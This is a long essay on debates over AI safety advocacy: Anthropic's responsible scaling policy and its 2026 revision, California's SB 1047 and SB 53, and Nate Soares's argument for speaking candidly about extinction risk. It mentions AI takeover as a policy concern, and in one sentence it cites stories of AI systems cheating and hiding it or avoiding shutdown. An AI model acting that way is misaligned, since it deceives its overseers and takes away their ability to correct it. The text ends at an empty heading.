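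The plainest statement came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on 27 October, three days after the essay. Karnofsky (2023) began *We're Not Ready* by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote in a heading that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. He wanted governments everywhere to halt general improvements in AI, along with work on the most useful chips and algorithms. He thought the pause, or a series of pauses with small advances in between, might need to last decades. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current course.

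This is close to the press release that Leahy and Alfour had wanted from Open Philanthropy, but Karnofsky was writing on his own behalf, and he gave odds for a world run by misaligned AI, which would not necessarily mean that everyone had died.

He was much less sure about the incomplete pause that campaigners might get. He thought a law capping American training runs at their current level would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. He thought a pause by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it, would probably be bad. He had low confidence in both judgments.

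Karnofsky, a leading supporter of RSPs, explained that several people had asked him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause. He also worried that others might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to things he supported, which was the problem Leahy and Alfour had complained about. One commenter found the first half of the post very close to his own views, but wondered how far conflicts of interest explained why Karnofsky ended up favouring RSPs. Another was surprised at how quiet Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy had been since GPT-4 came out.

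This evidence makes it hard to accuse Christiano or Karnofsky of hiding their views after October 2023. It is weaker evidence about the months before, because one post came out around the same time as the accusation and the other came later. The best evidence from before the essay is Hubinger's post and METR's definition, which warned that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough. Neither expressed a wish for an immediate halt.

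Leahy and Alfour also complained about emphasis, and a post on a specialist forum does little to correct that. An official who heard about RSPs at a conference might never learn that one of their best-known advocates would have preferred a pause.

### How an RSP could mislead anyway

Leahy and Alfour said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They also objected that the Alignment Research Center called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. That description is accurate, but it makes a moratorium sound like one of two unreasonable extremes. Adding that a moratorium was the safest option would change that impression.

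Karnofsky did something similar, though milder, when he called RSPs a good compromise with people who held different views. He listed three such groups, all less worried than he was: people who thought the risks far-fetched, people who expected to solve the problems in time, and people more concerned about staying ahead of other countries. He did not list people who wanted development to stop at once, although they were the ones objecting.

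In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos (posting as simeon_c, 2023) thought the policies gave a false picture of the danger, whatever their authors privately believed. He had worked on AI standards for about ten months and studied safety rules in other dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, both in likelihood and severity. It then looks for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and makes changes until the total is within the limit.

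Campos argued that RSPs skip the first step and go straight to lists of worrying capabilities. Anthropic called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive by itself in the outside world, but did not say whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. American regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. Campos raised a similar problem with a threshold the Alignment Research Center proposed. A model would cross it by making most people with a life sciences degree as capable of developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if the model could do this for only 10 per cent of them.

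He asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause extinction. Several gave answers above 1 per cent, and the highest was 5 per cent. He polled people he knew informally, so their answers are weak evidence of the actual risk, but they are why he thought "catastrophic scaling" might be a more accurate name.

Campos especially worried about what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company continue with a dangerous system if it fears that less careful competitors will otherwise build one first. He noted that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version. But he wrote that every lab thinks of itself as one of the good companies, so any of them could use the exception.

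Among other remedies, Campos wanted companies to be more candid by renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", saying that they could not show the measures were sufficient, and linking to a separate document describing the rules they thought governments should impose. A company that did this would be open about advocating a second-best policy. Campos considered RSPs "a pretty toxic meme" but wanted to keep his own tone constructive, and he worried that the mixture would please nobody.

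Hubinger replied that he found the post very frustrating. He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient but did not think this was the source of anyone's disagreement. He thought the question was whether putting them into law would make stronger laws easier to pass later, and he expected many more opportunities to legislate as AI grew more important to the economy. Campos thought there might be too little time for that.

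Readers of *We're Not Ready* disagreed about whether Anthropic had made its promise to pause clear. One critic complained that the company had not said when it would pause. A defender of the policy quoted several passages in reply and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Another reader found only one of those passages specific and pointed out that none gave the length of a pause. Someone else advised people at AI companies to be patient with misunderstandings if they did not want their critics to become more hostile.

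### Hidden connections in Washington

By early November 2023, Habryka had discussed the essay with Olivia Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and then moved to Washington. In their published dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Jimenez agreed that people who do not state their full beliefs make honesty harder for others, but the words "lying" and "cowardice" felt wrong to her. She used to make a very similar complaint but had since become more sympathetic to people who work with governments.

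Part of Jimenez's reason was that it takes a long time to explain how AI might take over the world, and longer still to connect that to a particular policy. She was often tempted to mention her fear of extinction briefly and then talk about terrorists and cyberattacks, which also worried her. She acknowledged that this misled officials about how frightened she was. She said that even advocates who mention catastrophe tend to talk about balancing innovation and safety in a way that does not sound as if they think everybody might die. She doubted that officials who mention catastrophic risk in their press releases were taking a 10 per cent chance of doom seriously.

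Habryka had the same trouble explaining his work to contractors and donors, and did not blame anyone for it, but he objected to people hiding their friendships. He had often heard that effective altruists in Washington recruited one another into important policy jobs, asked for silence about how well they knew each other, and punished people who talked openly. Outside Washington, a few people in AI governance had told Jimenez they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked. They wanted her to do the same, which meant she would look disloyal if she told the truth.

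Both thought secrecy was sometimes justified. Habryka gave the examples of dissidents under authoritarian governments and gay people in hostile societies. But he thought effective altruists were no longer entitled to it after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's main donors and lobbied hard in Washington. Habryka feared that officials would discover a powerful network whose members they could not identify, and respond with a purge like those of the McCarthy era.

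Jimenez thought the movement's bad reputation was partly undeserved, because journalists mentioned FTX but rarely the expertise of the movement's members. As a compromise, she would answer honestly when asked about connections and never ask anyone else to play them down, but she felt free not to raise the subject. Hubinger and Karnofsky did better in October, since both disclosed their ties to Anthropic before making their arguments.

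Much of the evidence in the dialogue is second-hand and names nobody, partly because of the subject. Habryka considered writing an account of the Washington network that named people. He expected it to make him many enemies, and he had promised to keep too many secrets to write it easily. Jimenez was also afraid, in part because publicity might make good plans harder to carry out.

Habryka and Jimenez also distrusted the accusers. Habryka said that Conjecture staff had once asked him to delete criticism of OpenAI, telling him their own inside game was going very well, so he felt uneasy hearing them condemn others for playing one. Jimenez had seen the company mostly play an outside game, but she thought it often left things out knowing that this would mislead people. She also said it had given her plenty of room to raise her concerns before she left. If they are right, Leahy and Alfour broke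 their own rule, but that doesn't show whether RSP supporters also broke it. Jimenez was disappointed that readers had mostly complained about the essay's hostility and said less about whether people should be more open about their fears.

The rationalist writer Anna Salamon's distinction between managing PR and protecting a reputation helps explain what troubled the two of them. *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not* (Salamon, 2021) describes managing PR as guessing which words might upset people and trying to avoid them. Because there is no fixed standard to meet, the fear grows and people end up communicating very little. Someone protecting their reputation, or honour, instead chooses a standard and tries to be known for keeping it, like the family in *Game of Thrones* that always pays its debts. One reviewer agreed that the two habits differ but was not sure that "honour" and "PR" were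 the best names for them.

An advocate who hides a friendship because somebody might object is managing PR, whereas one who follows Jimenez's rule has a standard that others can learn and hold her to. Having a standard does not settle how much she has to volunteer, because a person can keep a standard of never stating a falsehood and still mislead everyone. But it suggests a way to judge companies. Anthropic had published a promise to stop under certain conditions, and could build a reputation by keeping it.

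### Anthropic drops the promise

Anthropic's record was mixed even before 2026. In October 2024 it admitted that it had fallen short of its policy in a few small ways, such as finishing one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it added new capability thresholds. In May 2025 it switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, but also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

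Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and results like these persuaded few people.
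- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first.
- **Safeguards that one company could not provide.** Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, according to which security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. It now publishes one list of measures it plans to take whatever others do, and a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets public, non-binding safety goals and issues risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. It had always been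 free to do so, but the old policy had also added an obligation to pause.

The company also warned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new version avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens, and someone might have wanted the old promise for a similar reason.

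This is very close to the exception that Campos had attacked in 2023. The argument may be correct, since a pause by one lab could give the lead to a worse one. But competitors existed when Anthropic made the promise, and a commitment to stop only matters if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. The main change was that the government help Anthropic had expected by now had not come. In a headline, PC Gamer called the abandoned commitment the company's "defining safety promise".

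### Whether the forecast was right

A supporter could have been candid in 2023 and still wrong about what responsible scaling policies would achieve. Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger all expected the policies to make regulation easier. Christiano said he would have had significant reservations about them if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This analysis supports the forecast from outside the company.

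As Anthropic describes them, the laws require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Hubinger had hoped governments would go further and make the stopping conditions compulsory, and ideally stricter than the companies' own. Campos had doubted that labs would adopt ambitious policies without government intervention, and he has been closer to the truth on this point.

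Some readers had lost confidence well before version 3.0. At the start of 2025, one commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* still thought that RSPs backed by international regulation could be "pauses done right", but that voluntary ones were not. The commenter thought it unlikely that 80 per cent of companies would adopt reasonable policies in time, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet added its ASL-4 requirements. Hubinger correctly answered that government action had always been the second step of his plan, though the title does not mention it.

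Later in 2025, after the release of Claude Opus 4, Hubinger rejected a similar criticism as false. He pointed out that the policy by then specified which capabilities would trigger ASL-4, and that Anthropic had tested the model for them. On safeguards, however, the company still described its higher levels as "largely undefined" in 2026, and it removed the obligation to pause before they came into force.

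Nobody knows how regulation would have developed without RSPs, or if their supporters had campaigned for a moratorium instead. Leahy and Alfour predicted that coordinated honesty would gain more time than any scaling policy, but the AI safety community never tried it on the scale they wanted.

The change also raises a question about Anthropic's own candour. The company wrote in 2026 that it had recognised from the beginning that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. The original policy would have required it to stop in that case unless others helped, and people who took the promise at face value in 2023 were entitled to expect it to do so. The public record does not show whether Anthropic's leaders believed at the time that they would keep the promise. Christiano and Karnofsky had at least warned readers not to rely on such promises, since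 both wrote in October 2023 that voluntary policies would not be enough without regulation.

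## California's SB 1047 and Nate Soares's case for courage

In 2024 California nearly enacted some of the regulation that Christiano and Karnofsky had thought necessary. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters disagreed afterwards about why it had failed. Some thought it had asked for slightly too much, while Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought its drafters should have told the public what they were really afraid of. In mid-2025 he revived the charge of cowardice against people who talk to officials about AI without mentioning the risk of extinction.

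### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to very few developers. Until 2027, it would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train, plus expensively modified versions of them. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; and harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. It also included other harms of comparable gravity.

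Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test for dangers and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would publish a redacted copy and show the full one to California's Attorney General on request. It would also have to assess the model before releasing it, and could not release it if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Employees who took their concerns to the state would have legal protection.

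If a violation caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Soares later wrote that the bill "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". This understates the bill, which could also have stopped a release. But developers would have been the first to judge their own models. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would also have compared its protocol with those of similar companies, so carelessness across the industry might have lowered the standard for every developer.

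He was more accurate about what the bill left out. The bill's opening findings warn that AI without proper human control might help create weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons. Extinction would count as mass casualties, but neither the findings nor the definition of critical harm mentions it.

### Amendments and a modest sales pitch

Legislators changed the bill several times. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version used the term "hazardous capabilities" for abilities that would make the listed harms significantly easier to cause. The April 2024 text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, to which developers would report incidents. By August, legislators had removed the division. Developers would instead report to the Attorney General, and a nine-member board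 would approve updates to the definition of a covered model.

Not every change to the bill weakened it, though Soares complained that the legislature had "quickly defanged" it. A committee of the California State Assembly proposed removing an exemption that would have spared developers most of the duties for models they judged safe enough. It also proposed outside audits from 2028, which the final bill moved up to 2026. However, developers owed only "reasonable care", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Guide to SB 1047* as the default standard in common law. They did not have to prove that a model was safe or prevent every harm.

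Supporters stressed how little the bill asked for. Senator Scott Wiener said it would write into law the safety testing that companies had already agreed to do, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*. After the Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* listed the dangers as cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime. When the Senate followed by 29 to 9, Wiener called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) quotes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as calling it "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks.

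### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his letter to the Senate, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. Michigan Public (2024) reported his concern that strict rules could burden the state's leading AI companies while they competed globally.

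On the same day, Governor Newsom's office named three academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop guardrails for AI (*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024).

Few supporters believed that a broader bill might have survived, as the letter suggests if taken literally. Mowshowitz, again as thezvi, pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom had worried only weeks earlier about a "chilling effect" on small developers, and then faulted a bill that exempted them. He thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill. He listed concern for the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions as possible reasons for the veto. He found only one person, the policy writer Dean Ball, who defended even part of the letter as sincere.

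### What Soares means by courage

Soares is friends with some of the people who helped draft SB 1047, and had advised them to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and to propose rules strong enough to avert it. One of them took the veto as proof that this was terrible advice, since a slightly milder bill might have passed, but Soares (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*.

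Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what you think the real problem is. It does not require being rude or sounding certain. In his example of doing this politely, an adviser tells a senator what she believes, says he need not agree, offers to explain her reasons whenever he is interested, and suggests working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. This resembles the approach that several of Leahy and Alfour's critics had defended, in which advocates support a second-best policy while openly saying that it is second-best.

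Soares gave examples in the comments. A courageous speaker might say of superintelligence, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." A cowardly speaker who is just as worried about it might say that everyone can agree "it'd be bad if AIs were used to enable terrorists to make bioweapons". Both sentences could be true, but the listener can't tell from the second what the speaker is afraid of.

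Another of Soares's examples of a courageous statement would suit the head of an AI lab. The speaker says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that he is building it anyway because he thinks he will do it better than the next person. Soares thought that building it was perhaps a bit cowardly, but that making the statement was brave if it was true of the speaker.

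Soares listed his claims in reply to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and had questioned what one of his anecdotes showed. Shlegeris then complained that the original post had not made clear which of these theses it was defending. According to the list, people often have one concern, such as a reckless race to superintelligence, and talk about another because they expect it to be more palatable. Soares considers this a grave mistake for several reasons:

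- The substitute is often no more palatable than the real concern.
- Time spent on it is time not spent on what matters most.
- Listeners who are trying to understand the situation get confused.
- It can make enemies of people who would agree about the main danger but dislike the milder proposals.
- Listeners sense that something is off.

He added that people who voice their real concern while signalling that it is shameful and weird have not tested whether the concern would be well received. He also suspects many confuse "I would be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go badly if I said it".

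That is a believable mistake, but the point about shame also makes Soares's advice hard to test. When a plain warning fails, he can always say that the speaker seemed embarrassed. A fair test would have to define an unembarrassed warning before anyone knows how the audience reacted.

Soares quoted two Republicans to show that the SB 1047 message had confused people. Senator Ted Cruz had said that regulation would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation", and J.D. Vance that it would entrench existing technology companies and make it harder for new ones to compete. Soares inferred that politicians saw an ordinary young industry and an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to keep out competitors. He thought this was reasonable, because it was almost suspicious for the drafters to ask for annual reports if they really believed everyone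 was going to die.

One reader answered the last point with an example from climate policy. A person can demand an end to most carbon emissions and still support solar subsidies, because some politicians will accept only the subsidies. This seems right. A listener who knows about both positions has no reason to be suspicious, so the suspicion applies only to advocates who never mention the larger demand.

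### A dinner and some book endorsements

Soares's best anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about AI improving itself until a superintelligence wiped everyone out, which he thought could start in as little as three years. The other guests told Soares afterwards that they were surprised, and he says they have been more open at later meetings, with good results.

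Nobody else can check the story, because Soares is not free to share the details, but it is a clear case of a substitute concern wasting everyone's time. It is weaker evidence that candour persuades anyone, since the official was already worried before the dinner. Shlegeris made the related objection that the dinner was evidence about which beliefs officials will accept and had no bearing on whether advocates need the courage of their convictions.

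Soares's other evidence came from readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky were about to publish. He acknowledged that famous people he emailed without an introduction, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, mostly did not answer. Most people working in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, although some praised the book privately. Most of the people he reached through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, offered a solid endorsement.

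Soares found the response from national security professionals especially striking. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time to read it.

Five of the seven professionals (71 per cent) praised the book, but they were not a random sample, because the authors chose whom to ask and presumably avoided people they expected to hate it. Had the sample been random, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such professionals who would praise the book would run from about 29 to 96 per cent. Even so, people with reputations to protect warmly and publicly praised a book whose title predicts everyone's death. This surprised a friend of Soares who had worked on SB 1047, who said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of where the Overton window was.

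The LessWrong moderator who selected the post for the site's front page regretted having been so cautious in public in the past, and welcomed the encouragement. But they found the argument only moderately convincing, because it depended so heavily on how Soares had collected the endorsements. Someone had probably put a lot of effort into getting strong quotations, which makes them less representative. The moderator wanted proper research into which messages work on which audiences, and researchers have since run some controlled experiments.

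Soares needed to persuade politicians more than any other group, but their response supports his case least. No member of Congress who had praised the book in private would endorse it in public. Politicians risk very little by praising a book in private, and people had already warned Soares that officials tell supporters what they want to hear.

### Why the veto could not settle the argument

Soares admitted that he and his friend had each interpreted the veto to fit what they already believed, so it did not help anyone choose between their views. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

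Suppose there are two possibilities. The bill was either "too timid", so that a plainer one would have done better, or "too bold", so that a milder one would have become law. Soares gives the first possibility 80 per cent and his friend gives it 20 per cent. Both think that Newsom had a 60 per cent chance of vetoing the actual bill if it was too timid, and the same chance if it was too bold. Bayes' rule gives Soares's belief in "too timid" after the veto:

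(0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.8

Soares is still at 80 per cent, and by the same calculation his friend is still at 20. Evidence changes people's views only if it was more likely under one explanation than the other. If they instead thought a veto had a 75 per cent chance under "too bold" and 50 per cent under "too timid", Soares would drop to about 73 per cent and his friend to about 14, and they would still disagree almost as much as before.

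The example also leaves out a third possibility, that industry lobbying would have killed any version of the bill that imposed real duties. In that case, neither side can learn much from the veto about how to talk.

Someone who opposed SB 1047 because it was too strict would talk about China and new competitors, and so would someone who had missed its point. Soares gave two other examples of ambiguous evidence, from Cruz and Vance. Cruz had asked Elon Musk, rather dismissively, how real the prospect of killer robots was. Vance, asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought both remarks were bad signs, but he thought they were good ones because the two men were at least discussing the real danger.

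Shlegeris argued more directly that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and that fewer people would have agreed it was a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. The AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely would not have.

Soares did not name anyone. He replied that he had wanted a bill openly designed around the risk of extinction that cited the warnings of scientists and industry leaders, not the same bill with a few extra restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that his approach would make the bill less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted this memory might be hindsight. He thought the actual bill had done somewhere between no good and considerable harm to that debate. He said it had turned Cruz and Vance against regulation and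 prominent Democrats against doing much, and had implied that annual safety reports could largely solve the problem.

After this exchange, Shlegeris and Soares no longer directly contradicted each other about the vote. Shlegeris judged the bill mainly by whether it could pass and reduce the risk, and he thought it would have helped against an AI takeover. Soares judged it by what it taught people, but the campaigners behind it disagreed with him even on that. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action claimed that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. They had an obvious reason to describe a defeat that way, but even Newsom, in his veto letter, credited the bill with magnifying the conversation about threats from AI.

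Another commenter took a harder line than either. He agreed that a bill should have been stronger and clearer, accepted that such a bill was not politically feasible, and concluded that having no bill would have been better than passing the one that failed.

### The milder laws that passed

Newsom signed a different Wiener bill, SB 53, in September 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly described an earlier draft as "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047. Under that draft, the largest developers would publish a safety protocol, and a transparency report for each model they released. They would explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, defined as those causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but the state would not set particular standards for their plans. They would have 15 days to report a critical incident, rather than the 72 hours SB 1047 had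 allowed. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also became law, are milder than SB 1047 too.

The signing of SB 53 is better evidence than the veto, because one side predicted it more clearly. Suppose a milder law had an 80 per cent chance of being signed if SB 1047 had been too bold, and a 40 per cent chance if SB 1047 had been too timid. The signing would then lower Soares's confidence in "too timid" from 80 to 67 per cent, and his friend's from 20 to 11 per cent.

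Those numbers probably make the lesson look stronger than it is. A year had passed, AI had improved, and Newsom had promised in his veto letter to work with the legislature on an alternative. SB 1047 may also have helped by making a modest bill look like a compromise. If Soares's recollection of his advice is accurate, he never claimed that candour was the easiest way to get a bill signed. The laws do show that advocates can win something without constantly mentioning extinction. It is less clear that these laws would stop a company from releasing a model that might kill everyone, since a law that mostly requires publication depends on someone else to act on what the company publishes.

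### If you put the risk at 25 per cent

Soares thought some people sound vague in front of officials because they are used to arguing with colleagues about whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent. When an official asks how bad things look, they report that uncertainty. They forget they are quite sure that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless and should stop.

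Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, did not think he could honestly say the last part. He argued that, for someone at 25 per cent, a coalition to stop AI makes things much worse in many possible worlds, so he would have to specify what he wanted it to do. He compared this to leftists in Iran who had argued that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should end. They were right in a sense, but what mattered was how the regime ended and what replaced it.

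Someone replied that people with views like Ngo's often wish development would stop but, because they worry about endorsing a harmful way of stopping it, end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive. Ngo conceded that he had sometimes made this mistake and said he was trying to add more consistently that he obviously wished people just wouldn't do this. He still objected to the common claim that the situation is unacceptable by any normal standard of risk management. He thought there was no normal standard for the future of humanity, just as there was none for deciding whether Britain or America should join the Second World War.

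Shlegeris doubted that arguments about percentages explained much of the vagueness. He guessed that people sounded unsure because they feared their position was unpalatable, which is closer to Soares's main complaint than to a defence against it. He also thought the number of safety people working at AI companies did far more to make the situation seem less alarming.

The two men disagreed more about manner. Soares had advised people to share their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible. Shlegeris finds it annoying when people act as if something contentious is obvious, and he thought listeners would wonder whether the speaker took them for idiots. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, for example by treating "AI is a huge deal" as simpler than "the AI might want to take our stuff". Soares agreed that speakers should pay attention to what their listeners believe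 and should not pretend to find something obvious. He had mainly wanted speakers to stop treating a widely held worry as a fringe one.

A third commenter suggested that they were discussing two different things: how confident a speaker sounds, and how much of the strange part she is willing to say, which he called "frank futuristicness". A speaker at the maximum of frank futuristicness tells lawmakers about nanobots converting the galaxy into paperclips. A speaker at the minimum says that AI companies should face the same testing as vaccine makers and refuses to explain what could go wrong. He thought most people should say much more of the strange part than they do, but he didn't think they should go to the maximum.

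Soares could be careless about how confidently he stated his claims. He wrote that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small. One commenter cited Quintin Pope as a counterexample, a researcher who, as the commenter remembered it, put the chance of doom at around 1 per cent. A second had met educated sceptics with estimates that low, and advised Soares to delete the sentence because his argument did not need it.

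### Whether candour worked in 2023

One commenter had helped write a report on AI for the government, mostly in 2023, and had met fierce resistance behind the scenes to words such as "extinction" and even "AGI". He said pushing too far was counterproductive at that time. By 2025 he thought this was no longer true, because entire government offices now took AGI seriously. He gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The mainstream press had hardly covered it, but he believed everyone in the relevant circles had read it by the end of 2024.

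This supports Soares's advice for the present, but it also supports his friend's view of SB 1047. The friend had already pointed out that courage working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023.

Shlegeris thought the Overton window in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, an advocate who had spent two years discussing bioweapons would have lost little, and could change the subject once officials were ready. Soares disagreed. He thought stories about AI systems that cheat and then hide it, or that avoid being shut down, had done at least as much as new capabilities. He also credited blunt advocates who had spent years presenting such examples to members of Congress. Soares had started meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and their reception was a large part of why he proposed a book to Yudkowsky.

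The two explanations are hard to separate, because better models produced the examples that advocates then took to Congress. The report writer's experience casts doubt on Soares's account of 2023, though he and Soares may have dealt with different people. Congressional staff can be curious in a private meeting, but an official who puts "extinction" in a government report has to defend it to colleagues.

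### The book after publication

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* best-seller list. Soares had hoped it would, because he expected a best-seller to bring the subject national attention. Many people were willing to buy a book with that title, but the sales don't show that they believed it or that a politician would act on it.

Even some people who liked his advice did not endorse the title of his book. One commenter strongly agreed that people should stop acting ashamed of their views, but did not believe everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence. He suggested that people find a position they do have courage in. His own was that the threat is real and society should be doing more about it. Another had already ordered the book and expected to disagree with its title, but still thought people should be honest about their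 beliefs. Both thought people could speak candidly without sharing the title's certainty.

Soares had also thought there was a real chance that politicians, journalists and ordinary neighbours would take extinction seriously by the end of 2025. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with him by recalling the warnings of a few years earlier and concluding that "we moved on" to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. That was one podcast's impression at one moment, but it also let Soares explain his fears at length, so his bluntness had at least not made him unwelcome.

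### Artists, open source and other substitutes

A newcomer to LessWrong suggested the opposite approach. He proposed starting with jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, because people might then be more willing to listen to concerns about extinction.

An organiser who had spent about a year at PauseAI had believed something similar. She compared it to veganism, where people who give up meat for the environment often accept the moral case later.

 

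Recruiting people over issues other than extinction was harder than the organiser expected. PauseAI persuaded the people running a Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI", with about 80,000 members, to share its material, but this got no response. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organiser never worked out why, but concluded that even success would have taken the movement in the wrong direction, and that PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does. It can still protest about something more immediate, such as a lab breaking a promise, provided the signs and speeches explain why the promise matters.

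This failure is useful to know about because campaigners rarely publicise the audiences they failed to win over. It supports Soares's claim that substitute concerns are often no easier to accept. But it does not show that the same artists would have responded to a warning about extinction, because PauseAI did not try both messages on comparable groups.

Advocates who don't want AI to slow down also substitute one argument for another. Dean Ball, who had partly defended Newsom's letter, told the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that he originally entered the field to defend open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. He worried that without it, a few AI companies might become far too powerful. In his public writing, however, he tended to argue that open source was better for innovation and for spreading the technology. He believed those arguments too, but chose them to suit what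 he called the "locally optimal discursive environment". His host, Rob Wiblin, paraphrased this as saying things that make sense to people.

Ball told no lies, and advocates of every kind lead with the arguments their audience cares about. But a reader persuaded by his case for innovation could not have known that he held the view mainly for another reason. If that reader later decided that open source was bad for innovation, she would have expected Ball to reconsider, though he would have had little reason to. He could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding one sentence about his worry over concentrated power, without weakening his arguments about innovation.

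## ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers

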